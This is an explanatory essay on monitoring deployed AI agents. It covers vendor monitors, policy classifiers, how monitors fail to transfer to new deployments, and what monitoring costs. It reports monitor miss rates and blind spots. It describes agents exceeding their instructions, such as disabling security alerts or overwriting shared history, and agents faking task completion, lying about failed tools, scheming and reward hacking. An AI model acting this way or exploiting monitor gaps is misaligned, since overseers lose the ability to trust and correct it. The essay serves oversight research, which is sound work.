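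OpenAI itself adjusts the system to different kinds of work. Internal coding sessions skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer. When a case needs investigation, a security investigator looks for incidents that require someone to step in, while an alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. The two can read the same session and decide differently whether a person needs to see it.

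For some outside customers, flagged cases do not routinely go to OpenAI's own reviewers because of privacy and technical limits. Instead, the system can pause some conversations and ask the user to review what happened, and companies can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The bank could send alerts to its security team, but the dental practice doesn't have one. Its receptionist would have to decide what an alert means, and may be the person who gave the agent the faulty instruction.

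Claude Code's monitor combines general judgement with each organisation's own rules. Anthropic's fixed template has slots for these rules and explains how to work out what an action really does and whether the user authorised it. For example, if an agent writes a program and then runs it, the monitor must judge what the program does. A question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as permission to make changes.

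Anthropic explains that, by default, the monitor trusts only the code repository in which the agent is working, so it may block routine internal work until the organisation specifies what else to trust. A more capable model would still need this information, because an agent's session may not show who owns a storage account. Similarly, the bank has to give its monitor the address of its verification service, or the monitor can only guess whether a passport is going to the right place.

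A monitor can have all the necessary facts and still misjudge what the user wanted. The Claude Code monitor starts with a quick check that errs towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests, this check alone wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second check, which reasons at length about the actions the first one stopped, lowered the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

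In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, which did not give it permission to overwrite the shared history. This is a serious difficulty for the fourth view, because judging what a request covers is exactly what a general monitor is supposed to do. A stronger model may do better. Anthropic tried rewriting the monitor's instructions, but found no version that gained more than it lost.

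### Giving a classifier a written policy

An operator can also write a policy describing what it considers unacceptable and give it to a classifier, an AI model that sorts cases into categories. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a reasoning model that the company trained to take such a policy along with a text and decide whether the text violates the policy.

The bank's policy might define a violation as marking a document as reviewed when no earlier call had opened it, with an exception for duplicates that a staff member has already checked. The bank can change the policy without retraining the classifier. Unlike the program code that enforces Conseca's policies, the classifier can also apply conditions that require interpretation, such as "the summary must reflect the applicant's documents fairly", but it will sometimes interpret a rule wrongly.

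Any company can download this classifier, and even the larger of its two versions fits on a single data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. This would help the bank, because a monitor that reads whole sessions also reads applicants' passports, and sending those sessions to an outside company for review could create the leak that the bank wants to prevent. However, OpenAI built the model to classify text, for example by labelling online posts or filtering a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Following an agent through forty tool calls to see whether it skipped a check is harder, so the bank would have to test the model on recorded sessions.

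A written policy can matter a great deal when the unacceptable behaviour looks harmless. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) introduces PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether monitors can recognise when an agent's trajectory breaks a given policy. Llama Guard 3 and 4, Meta's classifiers for generally unsafe content, often labelled trajectories as safe when they clearly violated a policy. This could happen at the bank too, since marking a file as reviewed involves no violence, fraud or abuse. The result is weaker evidence against a general monitor such as OpenAI's, which uses a far more capable model and also receives the company's rules.

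Large organisations may have dozens of policies, and a classifier needs the one that applies to the case. *Jev-Guard* (2026) arranges policies in a tree, with branches for areas such as privacy, cybersecurity and legal compliance. A model first follows the branches to the relevant policy, then judges the case against it. Operators can edit the tree as their rules change.

In a test on 7,033 cases, the model chose the right policy 93.1% of the time and judged safety correctly 93.7% of the time. The two steps together averaged 240 milliseconds, fast enough to check many actions before they run. But the accuracy may be too low for an agent that rarely misbehaves. If the model made mistakes equally often on harmless and harmful cases, it would raise about 63 false alarms for every 1,000 harmless actions.

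*Jev-Guard* also tested a separate check that decides whether to permit an agent's actions. The check took 1.33 seconds per task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a language model doing the same job. Neither let through any observed violations, so the test does not show which is more accurate.

A classifier can reach the correct verdict without following the policy. It might flag a session at the bank because the applicant's name looks unusual, when the real violation was an unopened file. *ConsisGuard* (2026) therefore trains its classifier to give an explanation before its verdict, using only explanations that rest on the written policy and support the correct answer. The bank's compliance staff could read the classifier's explanations to find rules it repeatedly misapplies, although a plausible explanation may not describe how the classifier reached its verdict.

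### When the monitor shares the agent's faults

If a company uses its latest model as both the agent and the monitor, a fault in that model could affect both. Critics raised this objection soon after OpenAI published its March results. Some worried that a model might deliberately overlook another copy's misconduct, but unintentional mistakes can cause the same problem.

In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them. A monitor built on the same model might interpret the instruction the same way and miss the error. More context would not help, because the monitor would already have the instruction it misinterpreted.

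An OpenAI researcher who works on the monitor agreed that this was a concern. He still thought it made sense to rely mainly on the most powerful models, but said that OpenAI reviews every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. He also said the main problem so far had been agents fixated on completing their task, or on appearing to complete it.

Using several monitors helps only to the extent that they miss different things. Suppose each of two monitors misses 20% of harmful sessions. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of those sessions, but if they always miss the same ones, the figure stays at 20%. Older models from the same company probably share some training data and methods, so the real figure is likely to be between 4% and 20%. The operator can estimate it by planting known violations and counting how many get past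 both monitors. The operator should also count false alarms, since a second monitor can add its own.

Evidence that doesn't depend on a model's interpretation would protect better against a shared misunderstanding. OpenAI's comparison of conversations with network logs is one example, although a model still has to interpret the comparison. At the bank, a short program could check the files marked as reviewed against the document store's log. It would find the unopened passport even if the agent and every AI monitor had concluded that nobody needed to open it.

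## Whether monitoring rules and trained monitors transfer to new uses

A dental practice that cannot analyse its own agent has to use monitoring developed by others. Whether this works depends on transfer, which is how well a measure or trained monitor keeps its accuracy in uses its makers did not plan for. If monitoring transfers well, most operators need only a common list of measures or a single AI monitor. Otherwise, a monitor with an excellent record at an AI company could fail at a bank, possibly without the bank noticing.

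Suppose the bank buys a monitor that its vendor trained on coding sessions. The bank's logs may look so different from those sessions that the monitor misreads them. The agent may cause a kind of harm that was missing from the training data, such as marking a passport as reviewed without opening it. Or it may take an action that is familiar from coding sessions but has a different meaning at a bank, such as sending a file to an outside company. A single accuracy figure for a new use can combine these failures, although they need different remedies.

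### A theory of why safe behaviour transfers badly

Agents often transfer their skills to new tasks but not their safe behaviour. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this is partly inherent to safety, and not just a result of poor training, because a small change in a task can require a large change in how to do it safely.

Suppose a drone has to reach a point behind a tower, and the point moves half a metre to the right. A drone that ignores the tower changes course slightly, but one that must avoid it may have to pass on the right instead of the left, which is a completely different flight. Similarly, requests to email a test result to Dr Lee and to Mr Lee differ by a few letters, but a careful assistant would check first if Mr Lee is the user's manager.

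Mathematicians measure this kind of sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant. Take two tasks, and divide the difference between the right behaviours by the difference between the tasks. The Lipschitz constant is the largest value this ratio can reach over all pairs of tasks:

Lip(f) = sup ‖f(Q₁) − f(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖,

where Q₁ and Q₂ are tasks, f gives the right behaviour for each, and "sup" means the largest value, or the limit the values approach. Suppose an agent has learned one task perfectly and simply repeats that behaviour on a new task at a distance of 0.1. If the constant is 2, its error is at most 0.2. If the constant is 50, its error can be as large as 5.

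### What the theorem guarantees

Slutzky and colleagues prove their result for a simple kind of machine whose state x changes at each step according to

x′ = Ax + Bu + Dw,

where u is the controller's action, w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and the matrices A, B and D set how strongly each term counts. The task is a matrix Q that sets the cost of each kind of deviation from the desired state. Another matrix, R, sets the cost of acting and is the same for every task.

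For each task, K_unsafe(Q) is the controller that does best when the disturbances are random and average out to zero. K_safe(Q) is the controller that does best against the worst disturbances of a limited total size. Safety here means coping with trouble, and the theorem doesn't cover avoiding forbidden states. It reads

Lip(K_safe) ≥ c × Lip(K_unsafe), with c = α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)].

‖A‖ is the largest share of a deviation that can remain after one step if the controller does nothing. ‖B‖ is the largest effect that an action of size one can have, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is large when some actions are only lightly penalized. The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when deviations last longest in the direction where actions are strongest and least penalized.

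Since ‖A‖ can be close to zero, c can be arbitrarily large. A machine with a small ‖A‖ soon returns to normal by itself, so its ordinary controller has little to do and hardly varies from task to task. The proof shows that the worst-case controller must still vary by a certain amount.

The theorem needs three assumptions. First, deviations must die away quickly enough, which sets an upper limit on ‖A‖. Second, A, B and D must be symmetric and must commute with each other and with R, so that the problem splits into separate one-dimensional problems. Third, in at least one of the directions that determine α, deviations must persist to some extent and disturbances must have some effect.

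Even when all three assumptions hold, the bound may not guarantee that the safe controller is more sensitive to the task than the ordinary one. In one set of simulations, Slutzky and colleagues used ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, which gives c = 0.243/‖A‖. If ‖A‖ is 0.05, the safe controller is at least 4.9 times as sensitive as the ordinary one. If ‖A‖ is 0.3, c is 0.81, so the safe controller could be less sensitive. The first assumption allows ‖A‖ up to about 0.36 for these values, and c is below 1 over roughly the top third of that range.

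The simulations support the theory more strongly than the bound does. The estimated Lipschitz constant was consistently higher for the safe controllers than for ordinary ones, including when c was below one and when the matrices broke the assumptions. Slutzky and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the right controller from the task, using 80,000 tasks and keeping a fifth of them for testing. The network predicted safe controllers almost perfectly on the training tasks but much less accurately on new ones, with its squared error rising from about 0.01% of the squared size of the right answer to 12.7%. For ordinary controllers, the error was 0.13% on the training tasks and 0.14% on new ones.

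### Tests with a drone and a customer database

Slutzky and colleagues then ran two experiments outside the theorem's setting. In each, they trained a student to imitate a teacher and measured how much the student's actions differed from the teacher's on familiar and new tasks.

In the first, the student flew a simulated four-rotor drone to a target. It trained on 30 targets and was then tested on 10 new ones. The unsafe teacher flew to the target, ignoring danger. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another had learned to cope with pushes of up to 20% of the drone's weight.

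The other experiment used software for managing customer records. A small language model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, imitated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on tasks such as creating an account or updating a contact. Of the 30 tasks, 24 were for training and six for testing. The safe teacher received seven written rules, such as notifying the user before saving personal data and warning them before entering an implausible email address. The unsafe teacher received only the task. The student never saw the rules and had to infer them from what the safe teacher did.

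| Student | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids cubes | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, copes with pushes | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.77% | 16.93% |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48% | 25.94% |

The quadcopter figures are squared errors, measured in ten-thousandths of the squared size of the teacher's action. On new targets, the error was about six times as high with the teacher that avoided cubes as with the unsafe teacher, and about eight times as high with the teacher that coped with pushes. On customer records, moving to new tasks raised the error by 9.5 percentage points with the safe teacher and by 1.2 points with the unsafe one.

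The figures for customer records need some caution because they count how often the student's action differed from the teacher's by even one character, not how often it broke a safety rule. The safe teacher writes more messages to the user, and a sensible warning in slightly different words would count as an error. The experiment also used only six new tasks, although the gap is larger than the variation across eight repetitions.

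### How far the theory applies to monitors

Monitoring is easier than acting safely because a monitor only has to judge the action an agent proposes, not find a safe one. In the quadcopter experiment, the safe route can change abruptly when the target moves, but the forbidden cubes stay in place. A monitor with the rule "do not enter these cubes" could therefore apply it to every target without any training.

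A fixed list of rules also worked in the customer-records experiment. The safe teacher followed the same seven rules on all 30 tasks, and ordinary programs could check its compliance. The rules transferred to new tasks, but the student's imitation of them did not. Slutzky and colleagues didn't test a student that was given the rules, which would have shown how much of the problem came from having to guess them.

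The same list would do much worse at another company, because a rule can hold for every task in one deployment and still fail in another. One rule flags any phone number without exactly ten digits, which would include most British customers' numbers. Another requires a valid US state. A third requires the agent to notify the user about any deal above $5,000, which might be every deal at a firm that sells lorries.

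The theory applies more directly to a monitor that has to learn from examples what separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Suppose two similar requests call for different actions, and the right action for the first would be harmful for the second. The monitor has to approve that action for the first request and reject it for the second, and a monitor that has seen only the first may well get the second wrong. This is a reason to expect trained monitors to transfer poorly, but judging an action could still be much easier than choosing one, so we need tests of monitors to find out how poorly they transfer.

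### Unfamiliar formats

An attempt to leak protected data can appear as a user's request, a tool call deep in an agent's log, or a message between agents. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors recognise harm when the format changes. It used three collections of cases. ATBench contains long agent trajectories, and DynaBench and PolicyGuardBench both test monitors against a given policy.

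They scored each monitor with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of flags that are correct) and R is recall. A perfect monitor scores 100.

| Monitor | What its makers trained it for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Requests and replies | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| AgentDoG | Agent trajectories | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard | Policy violations by agents | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
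| DynaGuard | Policies written by users | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard | Several formats of the same case | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

PolicyGuard has the best score in the table on the collection it was built for, but its score is 80 points lower on ATBench. An operator who saw only the first result would not expect that drop. GPT-5.2 had no special training for this work, and its scores vary less between collections, which gives some support for using a strong general model.

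These collections differ in both content and format, so we can't tell from the scores alone which caused the drop. Pham and colleagues' training method gives better evidence. They had a language model rewrite 1,000 public cases, each as a conversation, an agent's log and a log of several agents. They then trained a small monitor to represent all versions of a case similarly. Before this training, the monitor scored 9.8 on ATBench and 4.3 on PolicyGuardBench. Without the part of the training that matched the versions with each other, its final scores were 24 and 27 points lower than with the full training. The monitor had apparently failed to recognise many harms because of how the logs presented them.

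UniGuard may distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones much better than a monitor that flags everything, but its F1 of 66.4 on ATBench doesn't show this. If half the cases are unsafe, a monitor that flags every case has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 67. About half of ATBench does seem to be unsafe, since another team found that a classifier that flagged almost nothing there was still right 53% of the time.

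Changing how much of a run the monitor sees can matter as much as changing the log's layout. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors on whole trajectories and on single steps, where the monitor has to judge an action before it runs. One monitor, AgentDoG, is a version of the general model Qwen3-4B trained on trajectories. This training raised its average F1 on whole trajectories from 63.3 to 77.8 but lowered its average on single steps from 69.2 to 61.1. A bank that tested such a monitor offline on whole trajectories and then used it to block actions could be worse off than if it had used the original model.

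A new format also makes a monitor's confidence less reliable. Many monitors give the probability that a case is unsafe, and the operator sets a threshold above which a person reviews it. Pham and colleagues compared these probabilities with the monitors' actual accuracy and found that every specialised monitor from other developers was off by more than 30 percentage points on at least one of the three collections. A threshold that sends the right number of cases to staff in one deployment could send far too many or too few in another. UniGuard's training reduced the average mismatch from 43 percentage points to 8.

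Adapting a monitor to a new format doesn't require a separate analysis of each deployment. A vendor can write one converter for each logging system, or train on several formats as Pham and colleagues did, and every customer with that system benefits. Even the dental practice could get this from its supplier. Pham and colleagues don't claim that UniGuard can handle new domains, tools or policies, so a bank that fixed the format would still have the other two problems.

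### Unfamiliar kinds of harm

Commercial monitors are hard to test on unfamiliar harms because their makers have usually trained them on every harm they could find. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations, then measured its recall on the excluded kinds.

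They also added two novelty detectors, which estimate how different a conversation is from the training data. One measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model, and the other measures how far the monitor's internal activity is from its usual range. They flag conversations based on a weighted sum of the monitor's score and the novelty score. The results below are for a monitor built on Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

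| Kind of failure | Recall of the monitor alone | Recall with both novelty detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Harms like those in training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (requests worded to get past safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding tool calls from the user | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
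| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Average recall on the seven unfamiliar kinds is 31% for the monitor alone and 39% with both detectors. The paper's averages, 39% and 46%, include the familiar harms. The monitor hardly ever caught the failures that most resemble an agent's work. In the training data, every tool call had succeeded and carried the label "safe", so the monitor seems to have learned that tool calls are harmless. When an assistant claimed to have added a task after the tool had returned an error, the monitor did not flag the claim. The bank's agent does something similar when it marks a passport as reviewed without opening the file.

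Feng and colleagues tested whether training a monitor on more kinds of harm helps it catch unfamiliar ones. They trained one monitor on six of the excluded kinds and tested it on the seventh. For comparison, they trained six monitors on one kind each and counted a case as caught if any of them flagged it. This controls for the possibility that one of the six kinds resembles the seventh. The monitor trained on all six kinds did much better on hidden tool calls and scheming, but about the same on most of the others. Training on more kinds of harm therefore helps with some unfamiliar harms, but an operator can't tell beforehand which ones.

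Zheng and colleagues got a much more encouraging result. ATBench sorts its cases by eight sources of risk, and they trained a version of StepGuard on only two, harmful user requests and planted instructions. On the other six sources it was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight and 49.6% for the model before training. On this benchmark, training on two sources worked almost as well for the other six as training on all eight.

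The two results may differ partly because the teams held back different things from training. Zheng and colleagues held back sources of risk, but different sources can lead to the same harm. A planted instruction and a faulty tool can both cause an agent to leak a file, and a monitor that has learned to recognise leaks may catch both. They also generated their training data with tools and risk types modelled on ATBench, so it had much in common with the test cases. Feng and colleagues held back the harmful behaviour itself. They also allowed only 1% false alarms on familiar conversations, which is a much harder standard to meet than being right three times out of four.

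Feng and colleagues' test is closer to the bank's real problem, because unopened documents are a kind of harm that may be new to a monitor for coding agents. However, their monitors are far weaker than those a large AI company would use. Recall rose steadily with model size, and the largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters. They also asked a general model to judge conversations against written principles, which is closer to the fourth view, and its average recall on the unfamiliar kinds of harm was only 14%. These low figures are a reason to test a frontier model on local harms, but they don't show that it would miss them, since it would probably do much better than the models in the study.

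Tailoring fixes this failure only for harms that somebody has identified. The bank's hazard analysis identified unopened documents, so the bank can write a rule for them or collect examples to train on. But the same analysis did not include the stolen password. For harms that nobody has thought of, the bank has to rely on general judgement, novelty detection or people who read a random sample of runs.

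Novelty detection needs some local adjustment too. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, which the training data did not contain. The monitor alone flagged none of them, but adding the detector that reads internal activity raised the share flagged to 98.4%. That share fell to 7.6% after they gave the detector 20 harmless Swahili examples, and recall on the harmful conversations hardly changed. This tailoring is easy and effective, and it doesn't require anyone to analyse hazards. It may not work as well at a bank, because translation changes every conversation in the same way, while a bank's unfamiliar documents differ from one another.

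### The same behaviour with a different meaning

Suppose an agent sends an identity document to an outside company in each of 100 runs, which would be allowed at the bank but would be a leak if the email assistant did it. A monitor that isn't told which deployment a run comes from has to give the same verdict in both cases. If it flags 70 of the runs, its recall on the leaks is 70% and its false alarm rate at the bank is also 70%. Training can't make the two rates differ, because nothing the monitor reads shows which deployment the run came from.

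In practice, an agent's log contains some clues about where the agent works, so a monitor can often guess the setting. But an operator cannot fix the problem by moving the threshold, because that raises or lowers both rates together.

Signals from inside the agent's own model have the same difficulty. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) studied a detector for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing the intended task. The detector reads the model's internal activity and gives a score between 0 and 1. Its makers had trained it on models generating text, and the paper examined what its scores meant when a model was choosing actions.

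One study placed agents in a simulated household that offered ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming to have finished. The agents used versions of the same Qwen model that differed in how much reward hacking their training data contained.

| Training data | Average detector score | Share of steps with an action that exploits the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| No reward hacking | 0.495 | 0.3% |
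| 10% mixture | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% mixture | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Only reward hacking | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The agent with the highest detector score exploited the task's scoring in 1.9% of its steps, while the one with a slightly lower detector score did so in 45%. The agent trained on the 10% mixture had the lowest detector score but still cheated far more often than the agent trained on harmless data. An operator who ranked these agents by detector score would investigate the wrong one first. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high score indicates a tendency, and that whether the agent acts on that tendency depends partly on its situation, including which actions are available.

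They then tried to predict whether the agent's next step would be bad, with and without information about the situation, such as the previous action, the position in the run and whether the agent had an opportunity to cheat. An operator who used only the detector's score to flag the riskiest-looking 20% of steps would catch 19.7% of bad actions, no better than choosing steps at random. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next word and the situational information raised this to 30.6%.

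For actions that exploited the scoring, though, the extra information didn't help by this measure. The detector's score alone caught 67.9% of them, while the fuller set of signals caught 60.3%. This makes sense if the detector is good at finding the particular behaviour it was built for and context matters more for the broad category of bad actions, which also includes invalid and pointless ones. The evidence is fairly limited, because there were only 184 exploiting actions in 7,322 steps, the household was designed to encourage this behaviour, and agents built on a second model, Llama, never exploited the scoring.

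False alarms are a problem for trained monitors too. In one of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons, AgentDoG recognised 98.8% of unsafe cases but only 26.5% of safe ones, so it would have flagged nearly three-quarters of the harmless actions. StepGuard kept a better balance, but its low false alarm rate did not transfer to every setting. When it blocked actions in two simulated workplaces, the agent's success on legitimate tasks fell by an average of only 2.8 percentage points. In AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, StepGuard still protected against harm, reducing the agent's score for harmful behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

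Zheng and colleagues built training data that may partly remedy this. For each unsafe run, they generated safe runs that were identical up to the risky step, along with a harmless run that used the same tools for an ordinary purpose. This teaches the monitor to look at the circumstances instead of treating a tool as dangerous in itself. Adding the harmless runs raised F1 from 69.2 to 75.2 on a test of single steps. A vendor can do this kind of training once for all its customers.

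It cannot supply local facts, such as the address of the bank's verification service, so tailoring is most clearly necessary for these. The tailoring can be simple. The address might take one line, and a generated policy like Conseca's can capture a difference that depends on the request. A full hazard analysis is worth the effort when the staff don't know which facts the monitor needs.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

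None of these studies compares a borrowed monitor with a tailored one in the same working deployment. Such an experiment would need several deployments, perhaps the email assistant, the coding agent, the bank's agent and half a dozen others, so that the result didn't depend on one unusual case. People who know each deployment would label its runs as acceptable or unacceptable. These people should not also build the monitors, because the tests would then contain only harms the builders had thought of.

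The experimenters would hold out one deployment at a time. Each monitor's builders could use data from all the other deployments, and would then run their monitor unchanged on the held-out one. Next they would add local information in stages, starting with a converter for the logs, then a page of local facts and rules, then 20 or 30 harmless local runs, and finally the measures from a full hazard analysis. At each stage they would set the threshold to give the same false alarm rate, say 1%, and measure recall.

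Let H be the monitor's recall in the uses its builders had in mind, A its recall in the new deployment without changes, and T its recall after some tailoring. The share of the loss that the tailoring repairs is

(T − A) / (H − A).

If a monitor's recall falls from 90% to 40% in a new deployment and a page of local facts raises it to 80%, the page recovers 40 of the 50 lost percentage points, or 80% of the loss.

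The test cases should also test each cause separately. The experimenters would test format by rewriting familiar violations in the local log's layout, and unfamiliar harms by using violations that occur in no other deployment. They would test meaning with pairs of runs that have the same actions but different correct verdicts, such as the identity document sent from the bank and from the email account. Monitors that receive only the run should do badly on these pairs, so it is more useful to compare different ways of supplying the context.

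The experiment is feasible. It would need about 80 violations for each monitor in each deployment to distinguish 80% recall from 60% with reasonable confidence. With 1,000 harmless runs, a false alarm rate of 1% could be measured to within about 0.6 percentage points. Real violations are rare, so most would have to be planted, and planted violations may be easier to spot.

If a strong general monitor lost only a few points in every new deployment, most operators could buy one and use it unchanged. If it lost a lot but a page of facts recovered most of the loss, operators could share the same monitor and tailor only the facts they give it. That seems the most likely result for failures of meaning, since so much depends on facts such as an address. The outcome is harder to predict for unfamiliar harms. A hazard analysis would be worth doing if it recovered losses that the page of facts did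 not. If neither recovered them, the bank would do better to spend the money on people who read a sample of ordinary runs.

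## What tailored monitoring costs and whether outsiders can check it

A page of local facts costs a bank very little, but a full hazard analysis may take skilled staff several weeks. The analysis also leaves the bank with measures that no other company uses, so a regulator can't easily tell whether the bank monitors its agent better than a competitor does. Whether the gain in accuracy is worth these disadvantages depends largely on how often the agent does harm.

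### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. The monitor catches 10 × 0.9 = 9 harmful runs but also flags 99,990 × 0.01, or about 1,000, harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

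br / (br + (1 − b)f).

When b is tiny, f has to be tiny too, or nearly all the flags will be false alarms. The table assumes that each flag takes one reviewer five minutes and that reviewers spend seven hours a day on flags.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are correct | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% | 1.3 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 47% | 0.2 |

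Five minutes is a guess. A reviewer reading forty tool calls may need half an hour. If every review took that long, the company would need 72 reviewers at the 1% rate.

The false alarms also make reviewers less reliable. At the 1% rate, each reviewer checks 84 flags a day and sees about three real cases every four days. A reviewer who has dismissed 99 flags in a row may well dismiss the hundredth even if it is real. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a third of the real cases, the company acts on six harmful runs a day instead of nine.

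Anthropic's published false alarm rate for Claude Code's monitor is 0.4% per tool call, not per run. If a run contains 40 calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996⁴⁰, or about 15%. That may be tolerable if the agent can try another way, but a company with about 100,000 runs a day that sent every flag to a person would have to review about 15,000 falsely flagged runs daily.

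### What tailoring has to save

Tailoring can save money by reducing false alarms or by catching more harm. Let N be the number of runs a day, k the cost of reviewing a flag, and L the average loss that the company avoids by catching one more harmful run. If tailoring changes the false alarm rate from f₀ to f₁ and recall from r₀ to r₁, it saves about

N(1 − b)(f₀ − f₁)k + Nb(r₁ − r₀)L

each day. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour, so a five-minute review costs $5, and a hazard analysis costs $100,000. If the analysis cuts the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, the company with 100,000 runs a day saves 900 × $5 = $4,500 a day and recovers its money in just over three weeks.

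The bank handles only 500 applications a day, so the same improvement would prevent 4.5 false alarms and save $22.50 a day. At that rate, the analysis would take 12 years to pay for itself. At a dental practice with 50 runs a day, it would take more than a century.

Smaller operators therefore have to justify a hazard analysis by the harm it prevents. At the same base rate, about 18 of the bank's runs would be harmful each year. If the analysis raised recall from 1/3 to 2/3, the bank would catch about six more of them, and the analysis would pay for itself within a year if each of those six would have cost about $16,000 or more. An account opened for a criminal could cost far more than that, but failing to open a passport file might cost nothing if the passport is genuine.

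Cheaper tailoring needs to save much less to break even. If a page of local facts cost $500 to write and reduced false alarms as much as the more expensive tailoring, even the dental practice would recover the cost in about 220 working days.

### Logging, running monitors and human review

Monitoring also has running costs. Writing in Tech Policy Press, Madhulika Srikumar and Vinh Nguyen divide them into logging, automated monitors and human review.

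They argue that a bank would find it impractical to log every model call, reasoning step and tool call, but give no figure. Storage alone is probably not the obstacle. If each run produced a megabyte of records, 100,000 runs a day would produce about 3,000 gigabytes a month, which would cost around $60 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Collecting the records is harder, because they are scattered among companies that don't share them.

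Reading transcripts can also be very expensive. METR and Redwood Research used AI to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries from the Hugging Face break-in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI analysis alone cost roughly $400,000.

A company can save money by logging less. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that network security teams often record only one data packet in 1,000. That works for measuring heavy traffic, but a company with 10 harmful agent runs a day would record one about every 100 days if it kept one run in 1,000. They also suggest monitoring high-stakes deployments more heavily, which is more useful here. Tailoring can go further by identifying which records a deployment needs. The bank's five measures require only a few records, such as the verification service's replies and the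 document store's log. But if the bank kept nothing else, it might be unable to investigate a threat that its analysis had missed, such as a stolen password.

For automated monitors, Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's outputs for policy violations. These at first raised the cost of running the model by more than 20%. Anthropic later reduced the extra cost from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough check only on what the light one flagged. The cost of such a system is

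c₁ + p × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the light check, c₂ the cost of the thorough one, and p the share of cases that go on to it. If the light check added 0.5% and sent 2% of cases to a check that added 23%, the total would be 0.5% + 0.02 × 23%, or about 1%. Anthropic's figures may not apply to agents, because a monitor that reads long trajectories has more work to do. The light check can also miss problems, as OpenAI's probes can.

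The figure for human review is less informative. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of people who work in security operations centres experience burnout, and that many of the alerts they handle are false. This shows that the job is hard, but burnout has other causes, such as night shifts, and the figure doesn't measure how long it takes to review an alert about an agent. Srikumar and Nguyen argue more convincingly that ordinary security staff may lack the expertise to review some flags. At a bank, for example, a reviewer may have to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against an applicant.

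Tailoring can shorten each review as well as reduce the number of flags. An agent might, for example, mark a passport as reviewed when the document store has no record of anyone opening it. If the flag includes these details, a reviewer can confirm the problem in a minute. If it only labels the session as suspicious, the reviewer may have to read the whole session.

### What outsiders can learn from published figures

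Companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to judge whether their spending on monitoring works. GovAI found that Anthropic and OpenAI were the only AI companies that had published anything about offline monitoring of their internal agents. It concluded that outsiders cannot tell from this information how effective either company's monitoring is overall.

Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain harmful actions, because real misses are hard to find. In the example with 100,000 runs a day, the monitor leaves about 99,000 unflagged, and one of them is harmful. Someone who read 1,000 of these a day would find a missed case about once every 99 days.

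Anthropic publishes the share of synthetic attacks that its monitors flag, but not the share that reaches a person after filtering. Suppose the system covers 95% of the agents' activity, the monitor flags 80% of attacks, the filters keep 90% of those, and reviewers escalate 85% of what reaches them. The company then acts on 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85, or 58%, of attacks, but could truthfully publish 80%. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the later stages and sometimes changes its filters without measuring the effect on recall. OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports leaves out anything the employees overlooked.

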